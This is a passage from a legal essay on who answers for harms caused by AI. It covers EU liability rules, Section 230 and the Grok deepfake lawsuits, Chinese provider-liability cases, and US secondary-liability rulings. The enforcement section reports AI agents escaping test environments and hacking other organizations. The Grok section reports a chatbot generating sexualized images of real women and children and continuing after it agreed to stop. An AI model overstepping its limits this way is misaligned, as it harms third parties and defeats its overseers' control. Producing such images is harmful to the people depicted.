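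In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Courts could also have presumed that a company's carelessness caused what its AI system produced, if the claimant proved the carelessness and showed that the causal link was reasonably likely. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it did so later that year. Technology companies and some governments had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, wanted to keep it.

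The proposal would have helped the woman most in a claim over the hiring tool, because the tool's maker would have had to produce evidence. Without the proposal, she still has a fairly good claim against the supermarket, because under European equality law, once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. Her claim against the software company or the developer is much weaker.

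The proposal would have done less about the fraud. The disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and for any other system a court would have presumed causation only if it was excessively difficult to prove. The woman would still have had to show that the developer was careless and that its model wrote the offer she received, and she may never find out whether it did. The main problem for a fraud victim is national law. French law lets people recover any loss caused by another person's fault, including lost money. German law usually compensates purely financial loss only if the defendant meant to cause harm or broke a law designed to protect people like the victim. A German court would have to decide whether Article 55 is such a law, so the same developer could owe her €500 in Lyon and nothing in Cologne.

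### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, but none of that money goes to victims.

The first known cases under the EU's AI rules involve no malicious users. Last summer AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three organizations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient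 and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

Bloomberg then reported that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson, who replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers.

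The companies' best defense is that the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models still in research or development. Lawyers told reporters in October that this puts the incidents outside the Act. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

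The Commission has two good replies. The first is that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, which would mean little if development were always exempt. The second is the view in its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that providers of models with systemic risk must meet their obligations even when they use the models only internally. That view rests on the Act's preamble, though, which cannot override an article. The exemption also has an exception for tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as planned trials, and the agents' hack of Hugging Face was unplanned.

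The outcome may depend on which models escaped. If a model was already on the market, the exemption for work before release should not protect its developer. If it was not, the lawyers' reading fits the text better. Under that reading, the Commission could not examine how a developer had tested a dangerous model until the developer released it, and a company that kept the model for its own use might avoid examination.

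## Grok and Ultraman: image generators and the legal shields of online platforms

The lawsuits against OpenAI and the European rules both depend on what the developer did wrong. American websites can often avoid that question because Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, protects them from liability for what their users post. That leaves the victim with a claim against the user, as in the last of the four allocations. In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photos of women and children into sexual images. Courts may now have to decide whether Section 230 also protects a company whose own model makes the harmful material.

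### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 after two rulings about early online services. CompuServe did not review what people posted on its forums, and in 1991 a judge held that it was not responsible for a libel it knew nothing about. Prodigy employed moderators, and in 1995 a judge held that this made it a publisher, responsible for its users' libels. An online service could therefore protect itself by not reviewing posts, much as a chatbot company under a duty to warn might protect itself by not reviewing conversations. Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, then members of the House of Representatives, wrote Section 230 to remove that incentive.

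Under the statute, courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company loses the shield for material it helped to make. A separate provision protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith. The shield does not stop federal prosecutions or copyright claims.

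The first major case was *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted a fake advertisement on AOL for merchandise with slogans glorifying the attack and listed Kenneth Zeran's home phone number. AOL removed the post when Zeran complained, but new ones appeared, and at the worst point he received a threatening call about every two minutes. Zeran argued that AOL was responsible, at least after it learned about the posts. A federal appeals court disagreed because the statute protects online services when they act as publishers, which includes deciding whether to publish or withdraw other people's material.

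The judges worried about over-censorship. AOL could not check millions of messages, and if every complaint could lead to a lawsuit, its safest response would be to delete whatever anyone complained about. A landlord could then silence a tenant's accurate review by calling it libel. Deleting the review would do AOL almost no harm, but it would stop the tenant from warning others.

Defenders of the shield also want it to end lawsuits early. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, makes this argument in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), which criticizes an August decision that Meta could not immediately appeal a judge's refusal to apply Section 230. Meta can afford a long case, but the EFF fears that small services cannot, even if they would eventually win.

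Courts have also used the statute against state laws that make platforms police their users. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that it overrides a Texas requirement to monitor and filter material. In California, Judge John Mendez ruled against a law that required platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. Mendez wrote that the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos", according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Musk's social network, X, was among the companies challenging the law, but Mendez's reasoning would not help X with images that its own chatbot made.

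### When a company helps to create the material

The leading case on that question is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, decided in 2008 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Roommates.com required people to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to decide which listings to show them. The court held that Section 230 did not cover the questionnaire or the matching, because the site had contributed materially to the alleged discrimination. Section 230 did cover a blank box where users could write whatever they liked. Roommates.com eventually won in 2012, when the same court decided that housing discrimination law did not apply to choosing a roommate.

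Under this material-contribution test, a platform does not lose the shield merely by providing a neutral tool. A search engine, for example, is not responsible when someone searches for a "white roommate". But an editor who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork turns an innocent message into a libel and, according to the Ninth Circuit, is liable for it.

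In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, who is also handling the Soelberg estate's federal case, applied the test to generative AI in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*. The plaintiffs had lost money on a Chinese penny stock that scammers promoted through Facebook and Instagram ads, some of which used the likenesses of well-known financiers. One of Meta's tools for advertisers uses AI to write text and produce images. When a Reuters journalist tested it by asking for an ad about earning 10 percent a week, the tool added its own lines about escaping life "paycheck to paycheck" (Tushnet 2026, *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything offensive. Seeborg replied that Section 230 protects a service that arranges what users provide, but not one that creates the information itself, and he allowed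 the claims for negligence and aiding fraud to proceed.

Seeborg assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and other judges need not follow him. He also accepted that Meta's automated ad review could have given the company knowledge of the fraud. Tushnet objects to this part of the ruling too, because she thinks it punishes Meta for reviewing ads at all.

A broad reading of "contribution" could also remove the shield from ordinary websites. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) criticizes a ruling against LiveRamp, which runs a marketplace for personal data. The judge denied the shield to any company that "contributes to or shapes" content. Nearly every website shapes what its users post, if only by offering categories or ranking results. AI developers are easier to classify as contributors than most websites, because their models write the text or draw the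 picture, which is much more than arranging it.

### What people did with Grok

Starting in December 2024, paying users of X could tag Grok's account under someone's photo and ask for an edited version, which Grok posted publicly as a reply. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, xAI opened image generation to all X users in December 2025. Users soon gave Grok instructions like "Remove her clothes." A woman from South Carolina says she posted a fully clothed photo of herself on January 2 and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted an altered version.

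*Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026), a statement from Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul, cites an analysis that counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, roughly 23,000 of which appeared to show children. These totals include images of people in bikinis and underwear as well as nudity, so not every image was illegal, but even a small share would be a very large number of illegal images.

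On January 3 Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This likens Grok to a site that hosts users' uploads and holds only the users responsible. xAI acted on this view in July, when it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. The suit may deter some people, but any damages would go to xAI, and the women and children in the pictures would have to sue for their own.

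On January 8 xAI limited the feature on X to paying subscribers. A week later it said it would stop Grok's account on X from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing. Musk said at the time that Grok was supposed to allow nudity above the waist for imaginary adults when users turned on adult content. Under this policy, the model has to tell real people from invented ones, which is hard when it generates a picture from a text prompt but easy when the user starts with someone's photo. A developer could block all requests to undress someone in an uploaded photo. It wouldn't have to know the user's intentions to do this, although the rule would inconvenience a few honest users, such as a swimwear company editing pictures of its own models.

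### Investigations and new laws

The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them to the network in Europe. This requirement applies before a feature is released, unlike a rule about removing posts. Fines under the act can reach 6 percent of worldwide sales.

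Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on January 12. The Online Safety Act covers images that people share on X, but Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the stand-alone Grok service because of how the act treats chatbots. Britain also brought into force a law against creating such images, which applies to the person who makes them.

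California's attorney general announced an investigation into xAI on January 14 and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI*. On January 23, a group of 35 attorneys general demanded that X let people stop Grok from editing their pictures and asked for safeguards beyond putting the tool behind a paywall, as Caribbean Life reports in *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content*. A paywall reduces the number of people who can make the images and gives the company a payment record for each user, but it does not change the images the model can produce.

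Virginia and Oregon later filed separate suits on November 23 against SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February, and related companies. According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), the states claim under consumer protection law that the companies misled people about their safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice. The penalties could reach $2,500 for each willful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon.

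These claims are well designed to avoid Section 230 because they concern the company's own public statements about its safeguards, which involve no other content provider. X's safety team replied that the rules forbid such images and that users deliberately got around the safeguards. Some users may have done so, but "remove her clothes" is a direct request. Virginia also alleges that people could still make abusive images after the company restricted some features to paying users.

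Minnesota went further by banning the tools themselves. The state can fine companies that enable people to make nude images of real people. Legislators passed the ban by 197 votes to 1, and it took effect on August 1, according to the Minnesota attorney general's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI sued five days before the ban began, and Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it, partly because the company had waited nearly twelve weeks after the law passed to sue. xAI said it would suspend features in Minnesota for fear of the fines, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

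Turning off features in one state is a crude safeguard that may also block lawful pictures, as defenders of Section 230 would predict. On October 2, a federal appeals court temporarily blocked Minnesota's ban on "nudified" photos while xAI argues that it is unconstitutional (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

### St. Clair v. X.AI and the class actions

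Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January. According to Newsday, she alleges that users had Grok alter a photo of her at 14, fully dressed, to show her in a bikini. She also alleges in her complaint that Grok agreed to stop making sexualized images of her but made many more. Her lawyers call Grok an unsafe product and a public nuisance, which are claims about what xAI built rather than what it published.

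No court has yet ruled on those claims, because the parties are still fighting over which court should hear the case. X's terms of service require users to sue the company in Texas, and xAI filed its own suit there against St. Clair for suing in New York. In January, a federal judge in New York denied her request for an immediate order against the company, and later decided to send the case to Texas. St. Clair asked a higher court to cancel the transfer. In the latest reported ruling, in July, the judge refused to put the transfer on hold because she had not shown that she was likely to succeed, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). In August, xAI asked the Texas court to keep its suit against her alive, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

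A proposed class action in San José has gone better for the people pictured. Law360 reports in *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* that a federal judge there refused to pause the case or move it to Texas. xAI had argued that three of the four plaintiffs accepted its terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use X. The plaintiffs' lawyers reply that xAI has not shown which screens their clients saw. Many of the people a social network's chatbot can hurt have a contract with the company, unlike the warehouse owner.

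The complaint does not allege that the fourth plaintiff uses X. In February she learned that police had arrested her father on charges involving child sexual abuse material. She alleges that he used Grok to alter childhood pictures of her, and nobody posted them on X.

### Host or author

xAI can make a reasonable argument that its users are the authors. They chose the victim, supplied the photo and gave the instruction, and Grok did nothing until they asked. Roommates.com demanded the answers that got it into trouble, whereas Grok asks for nothing. A company that sells photo-editing software is not usually responsible when a customer uses it to fake a nude.

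But the maker of photo-editing software does not need Section 230, because it neither hosts nor publishes the picture. If it avoids liability, that is because the customer's choice breaks the chain of causation or the software is not defective. With an image generator, the user's photo is usually innocent, and the harm comes from the naked body, which the model invents. This is close to an editor making a sentence defamatory by deleting the word "not". Grok then posted many of the results from its own account. xAI also decides which instructions Grok will refuse, so the tool is hardly neutral.

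The better view is that the generator is at least partly an author, which is enough to lose the statute's protection. Cox and Wyden have both said that they did not mean to protect companies from claims over what their AI models create, though their opinion does not bind judges. Swift (2026), in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, wrote in January that it was far from certain that the Grok scandal would lead to a ruling on the question. The rulings in St. Clair's case and in San José have mostly concerned where and when the cases should proceed.

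A court that accepts this view would still have to distinguish making an image from leaving it online. The fourth plaintiff in San José complains only that the images were made, so xAI was never a host of them. The other three also reported the images to X. If they claim that X was too slow to remove the images, X Corp., a separate company in the same group, could argue that the images came from another provider and that *Zeran* protects it.

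*Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) describes a case in which the two functions are more separate. People who say AI tools made explicit images of them as children are suing xAI and Stability AI, best known for Stable Diffusion, an image model anyone can download. When someone runs such a model at home, the developer hosts nothing, so the statute gives it little protection.

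Text will produce closer cases. A chatbot that quotes a false accusation from a website works much like a search engine, while one that invents the accusation creates new content. The program that opens the warehouse doors is also new content, even though the thief supplied the software it attacks. Developers therefore probably cannot rely on Section 230 when their models give criminals the most help.

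Even if xAI lost its legal shield, St. Clair would still have to prove that Grok's design was defective or that xAI was careless. Her case would be easier than the warehouse owner's, though, because the harm is the image itself, which Grok made, so she does not have to show that a model's advice led to a later crime.

The argument that liability leads to over-censorship is also weaker when a company's own system produces the content. AOL had to judge messages that strangers wrote, without knowing whether they were true, while xAI can test its own model before release and adjust what it will make. Liability might still lead a cautious developer to refuse political satire or medical illustrations, which would be a loss to honest users. But a refusal doesn't delete anything people have already said, and the user can still create the satire another way.

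### Notice and removal

American law has a third arrangement between complete protection and full responsibility, in which a host keeps its shield if it removes material after a complaint. Congress adopted it for copyright in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A site that stores users' files does not owe damages for infringing ones if it did not know about them, removes them promptly after a notice and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. The site does not have to search for infringement. A user who thinks a notice is wrong can object, and the site can then restore the file unless the copyright owner sues.

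The *Take It Down Act*, which became law in May 2025, applies a similar idea to intimate images, including AI-generated ones. It makes publishing such images without consent a federal crime. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalize platforms that don't.

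The act helps people who find their pictures on X, but it has large gaps for image generators. It punishes publishing images rather than making them, so it does not cover a father who keeps the pictures to himself. Its removal duty applies mainly to sites where users share material, which probably excludes a chatbot that shows an image only to the person who requested it. The act defines an intimate image as one showing nudity or sexual conduct, so a picture of someone in a bikini usually does not qualify. At the rate measured in January, Grok could have made more than 320,000 sexually suggestive images in the 48 hours a platform has to remove one.

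Removal rules give companies little reason to build safeguards before release, because a company's costs depend on how many people complain rather than how many it harms. Suppose a filter would cost $5 million and prevent 100,000 illegal images. Without it, 2,000 of the people shown would find out and complain, and each removal would cost $20. The filter would then save the company only $40,000 under a removal rule. If the company instead owed $1,000 to each person shown, the filter would save it up to $100 million. The real figures would differ, and many victims would never sue, but the gap is wide enough that the point should hold.

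Notice and removal makes more sense for hosts than for developers of image generators, because a host often learns about a harmful file only when someone complains, while a developer can prompt its model to see what it will produce.

### Chinese courts and the provider's duty of care

Chinese law starts from the opposite position to Section 230. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public are responsible as producers of online content. Courts still have to decide how much care each company owes, and in three cases the duty varied with the company's role. Two of the cases concern Ultraman, a superhero from Japanese television, and both were brought by the company that holds the rights to the character in China.

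| Court | What the provider did | Precautions the judges considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou Internet Court, February 2024 | Sold access to an image model that another company had built | Blocking prompts, a complaints channel, warnings to users, labels on AI images | Liable for its own infringement, 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) |
| Hangzhou Internet Court, 2024, upheld on appeal that December | Ran a platform where users trained and shared image models | Reviewing what users shared, with more care when infringement was obvious | Liable for helping users infringe, 30,000 yuan (about $4,200) |
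| Hangzhou Internet Court, made public in January 2026 | Ran a general-purpose chatbot that gave a false answer | Blocking illegal content, using accepted methods to improve accuracy, clear warnings | Not liable |

In the Guangzhou case, a subscriber who asked for Ultraman could get a picture very like the original. The company had only deployed the model, but the court treated the images as the company's own copies and held it responsible for them. The company had begun to block the word "Ultraman", but users could still get the character through related words, such as the name of a particular Ultraman. The court required stronger measures, so that ordinary prompts about the character would no longer produce the protected design. It refused to order the company to delete Ultraman from the training data, because the company had not trained the model.

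A complaints channel and labels would not have stopped the pictures, so they do little for safety before release. The blocking order does more because it is defined by what the model produces, and a company can check whether it complies by entering the prompts customers would use.

In the first Hangzhou case, users uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train small add-on models, which other people used to make more pictures. Because users trained the models and generated the pictures, the court did not treat the platform as the direct infringer. It asked whether the platform should have known about the infringement and what it could reasonably have done. Ultraman was famous, the platform displayed the models prominently and made money from the service, and it blocked the material after the lawsuit began. The judges concluded that it could have acted earlier. In American terms, the platform was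 a host, and *Zeran* would have protected a host like it from most claims other than copyright.

The chatbot case began when a man asked about a university and got wrong information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued for 9,999 yuan. The court held that a chatbot cannot make a binding promise for its company and that the service was not a product subject to strict liability, so the company had to pay only if it had been careless.

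The judges held that a provider must strictly prevent content that the law forbids but need not guarantee that every other answer is true. For ordinary mistakes, it must use the technical methods common in the industry and warn users clearly about the limits of the service, with more prominent warnings where an error could injure someone. The company had done this, and the man could not show that the wrong answer had caused him any loss.

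The Guangzhou approach would transfer well to Grok, although copyright is an easier subject because a company can recognize Ultraman but not the face of every private person. A developer can block requests to undress a woman without identifying her, and xAI's staff could have tested an ordinary prompt like "Remove her clothes" before they opened the feature to everyone. But the damages in the Ultraman cases were too small to influence a large developer, and Chinese courts do not have to follow one another's rulings the way American courts must follow higher courts.

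## Gun makers and internet providers: when a seller answers for its customers' wrongs

Section 230 protects companies that publish other people's words, but it doesn't cover gun sales. Gun makers, like most sellers, are subject to the rules of secondary liability, which make a company pay for helping, inducing or profiting from someone else's wrong. Between 2023 and 2026 the United States Supreme Court applied such rules to social networks with terrorist users, to gun makers whose products reached drug cartels, and to an internet provider whose subscribers pirated music. The companies won all three cases, and no justice dissented. AI developers will cite these rulings when victims try to hold them liable for what users did.

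### Terrorists on social networks

In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a federal statute that lets American victims of international terrorism recover damages from anyone who aids and abets an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family said that ISIS had used the platforms to recruit followers and raise money, and that the companies knew this and removed too little of its content.

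In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court unanimously ruled for the companies. It defined aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" (quoted in Willamette Law Online, *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, 2023). The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) explains that courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so weak evidence of one requires strong evidence of the other. A failure to act rarely counts as assistance unless the company already had a duty to act.

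The Court's main guide was a 1983 case about Bernard Welch, a burglar who killed a doctor during a break-in. Linda Hamilton, who lived with Welch, had kept the books for his sales of stolen goods. Although she was not there and had not planned the killing, an appeals court held her liable for it because she had helped to run the whole criminal business. The social networks had done nothing comparable for ISIS. Their software recommended ISIS videos to some users, but it matched every kind of video with whoever seemed likely to watch it. The Court wrote that the companies "at most allegedly stood back and watched", a phrase Justice Elena Kagan (2025) later quoted in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*.

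### The 2005 gun statute and Mexico's lawsuit

Gun makers have much stronger protection. In the late 1990s Chicago, Bridgeport and other cities sued them over gun violence. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars lawsuits against makers and sellers of firearms over "the criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun by someone else. The law also bars claims of ordinary negligence, so a victim can't sue even a careless company unless an exception applies.

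One exception is negligent entrustment, the rule against handing a dangerous thing to someone known to be unfit. In Missouri, a mother warned a gun shop that her daughter was mentally ill and asked it not to sell her a gun. The shop sold her one, and she killed her father with it. Missouri's supreme court let the claim proceed even though the shop had sold the gun rather than lent it. The shop settled for $2.2 million in 2016.

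Victims can also sue over a defective gun, but if someone committed a crime by deliberately firing it, the statute treats that act as the sole cause of the injury. In a Pennsylvania case, a boy shot his friend with a pistol that he thought could not fire without its magazine. The victim's parents argued that the pistol should have had a common safety feature that stops it from firing with the magazine out. In 2020 an appeals court held that the statute barred their claim because the shooter had been guilty of involuntary manslaughter. The court then struck down the statute as unconstitutional, though most courts have upheld it.

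Finally, a company loses its protection if it knowingly violates a statute on the sale or marketing of firearms and the violation causes the harm. Families of victims of the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting used this exception against the rifle maker Remington. In 2019 Connecticut's supreme court agreed that promoting criminal conduct in advertising could violate the state's unfair trade practices law. Remington's insurers later paid the families $73 million.

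Mexico relied on the same exception when it sued seven American gun makers in 2021. The country has only one gun store, and its government says that up to 90 percent of the guns police recover at crime scenes came from the United States. Mexico's basic complaint was that the manufacturers had been careless, but the 2005 statute bars that claim, so Mexico argued that they had knowingly broken the law by aiding and abetting dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers. It alleged that the manufacturers supplied dealers they knew were breaking the law, refused to impose controls such as a ban on bulk sales, and designed guns to appeal to the cartels, including a Colt pistol with a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

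Writing for a unanimous Court, Kagan had little doubt that some dealers sell to traffickers and that the manufacturers know it, but she found that this showed only indifference. The manufacturers sell to distributors, which sell to dealers, and Mexico had neither named the crooked dealers nor given any reason to think the manufacturers knew who they were. Kagan treated the manufacturers' failure to police independent dealers as an omission, and she noted that many law-abiding people buy military-style rifles and pistols with Spanish names.

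Kagan contrasted the gun makers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Court upheld in 1943. The pharmacy sold a small-town doctor about 300 times as much morphine as an average physician needed. It gave him special discounts, pressed him to buy more and continued after the federal narcotics bureau warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. The gun makers sold to every dealer on the same terms. Kagan doubted that selling this way could ever be aiding and abetting, even if a manufacturer knew which dealers were breaking the law.

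The exception may become even narrower, because Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in a separate opinion that victims might need an earlier court finding that the company broke the law. The Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* agrees that companies should not have to answer criminal accusations in a civil lawsuit. But under Thomas's reading, most victims could use the exception only if a prosecutor or regulator had already won a case against the company.

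### Music pirates and their internet provider

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other record labels sent Cox 163,148 notices linking particular connections to illegal copying. Cox sent warnings and temporarily suspended accounts, but subscribers risked losing service permanently only after 13 notices. In that period, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for piracy and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the amount but agreed that Cox was liable, because it had kept serving customers it knew would continue to infringe.

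The Supreme Court reversed that decision in March 2026. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended people to use its service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service is "tailored to infringement", meaning it has no substantial lawful use.

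The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) traces this rule to two earlier cases. In 1984 Sony avoided liability because people could use its Betamax video recorder lawfully, for example to watch a television program later. Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software, lost in 2005 because it had marketed the software to former users of Napster, a service known for music piracy.

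Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. She wrote that someone who gives a gun to a person they are certain will shoot somebody can be liable for aiding the shooting, even without wanting it to happen. Cox had no such certainty about any individual, because each notice identified only an internet connection, which a household, a dormitory or the customers of a smaller internet company might share.

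### Applying the rulings to an AI developer

Under these rulings, a victim must show that the company actively helped with a wrong and intended the help to succeed. A company isn't liable merely because it knew some customers were breaking the law, was indifferent or failed to cut them off. The details vary because the cases involved a terrorism statute, federal criminal law and copyright. State courts can also apply different rules to claims under their own tort law.

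Suppose a developer's security team publishes a report saying that swindlers use its chatbot to write fake job offers. The developer knows about the fraud only in general, as the social networks knew about ISIS, so a victim could not treat it as the swindler's accomplice, even if it could have done more to find the swindlers. An advantage of this rule is that a developer can study and publicize misuse without becoming responsible for all of it.

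The developer's position is weaker if an investigator reads one user's conversations, sees that the user is running the scam and leaves the account open. If the wrong were copyright infringement, *Cox* would still protect the developer. But in an ordinary fraud case, a court could follow Sotomayor and infer intent from near-certain knowledge. California courts already accept that a bank can aid a customer's fraud through routine transactions if it actually knows that the transactions assist that specific fraud. Closing the account would be the developer's best protection. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, who accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting, will have to explain why OpenAI banned the shooter if it wanted her to succeed.

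Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, criticizes the *Cox* majority for treating a service like a product. Sony had no further contact with people who bought its video recorders, but a service provider has a continuing relationship with its users and can cut off one it learns is breaking the law. This criticism applies better to hosted models than to internet access, because a developer can also read the user's requests and the model's replies. But if the swindler uses another company's app built on the model, the developer may know only that the app sends it suspicious requests. The app's owner is then in much the same position as the distributors in the gun case.

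A company that sells a chatbot on a criminal forum as a tool for writing scam emails would probably lose in court, as Grokster did, because it encourages the crime. A developer might also lose if its sales staff offered bulk discounts to an account that its investigators had flagged for fraud, much as Direct Sales offered them to the doctor. But a general-purpose model that writes a break-in program for one thief is not "tailored" to burglary in the sense that *Cox* uses, even if the program is designed for particular locks. The word describes the service as a whole, and the model has many lawful uses.

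Even a company that builds technology for a wrongdoer may escape liability if no law allows the victim to sue. Members of the Falun Gong religious movement accused Cisco of developing surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government persecute them. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action Under Alien Tort* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco by six votes to three in June. It held that judges cannot create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute, which foreigners have used to bring human rights claims, and that a separate statute on torture does not cover aiding and abetting.

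### A chatbot writes the answer

A chatbot composes a reply to each request, while gun makers do not design a new gun for each buyer and Cox did not choose which songs its subscribers copied. A chatbot's developer therefore can't say that it only stood back and watched. The Court also stressed in *Taamneh* that the social networks had not encouraged or advised ISIS, but a chatbot gives advice when it tells a thief which door to attack first.

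This weakens the developer's claim to be passive, but the victim must still prove intent. A locksmith who cuts a key for a burglar has actively helped him, but is not an accomplice if the burglar seemed to own the house. The chatbot's developer may know even less than the locksmith, since its employees may never see the conversation. Judges have little guidance on whether a model's apparent understanding of a request counts as its developer's knowledge. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service providers*, expects companies to cite *Cox* in disputes over AI misbehavior that no one intended.

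The stronger claim against a developer usually concerns its own carelessness. If tests before release showed that a model would write convincing scam letters for anyone who asked, the developer may have been negligent to release it unchanged, even if it did not want the scams to succeed. None of the three decisions rules out such a claim against an AI developer. The gun makers were safe from Mexico's negligence claims only because Congress had passed a special statute to protect them. *Cox* helps a developer when the user infringes a copyright. But if a court decides that the developer made the infringing copy, as the Guangzhou court decided about the Ultraman pictures, the developer is responsible for its own infringement.

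### Whether AI developers should have a shield

One argument for protecting developers is that many legitimate businesses have some criminal customers. Mayer Brown (2023) notes that plaintiffs had used the terrorism statute against banks, energy companies, drug makers and news organizations. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In WLF Victory, Supreme Court Clarifies Limits of Aiding-and-Abetting Liability* (2025) welcomes the gun ruling because it requires more than the routine sale of a legal product for liability. A broader rule could also lead to the over-censorship that worried the judges in *Zeran*, as the Knight First Amendment Institute warned in *Taamneh*. An AI developer afraid of lawsuits might refuse to help a bank write sample scam emails to train its staff.

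These are good reasons to require intent before a developer shares a swindler's guilt, but weaker reasons to protect a developer from claims about its own negligence, the way the 2005 statute protects gun makers. In her separate opinion in the gun case, Jackson explained that Congress wanted legislators rather than courts to decide how to regulate guns. Licensed gun dealers must check buyers' backgrounds and keep records of sales. The United States has far fewer rules for general-purpose models, so a similar shield for AI developers would block lawsuits with much less regulation to take their place.

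Sotomayor objected in *Cox* that unconditional protection removes the reason to be careful. The 1998 copyright safe harbor rewarded internet providers for cutting off repeat infringers. After *Cox*, they are protected whether or not they do so, and Cox's lawyer conceded that the safe harbor would no longer do anything. Gun makers had also responded to the threat of liability before Congress removed it. In 2000 Smith & Wesson, facing many lawsuits, agreed to sell only through dealers that followed certain restrictions. Two decades later Mexico sued it and other companies for refusing to impose similar controls.

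The intent test still gives developers some reason to build safeguards. In *Grokster*, the companies' failure to develop filters helped show that they wanted people to use their software for piracy, though the Court said this failure would not have been enough by itself. A developer that advertised its model as uncensored and had no fraud filter would face similar evidence of intent.

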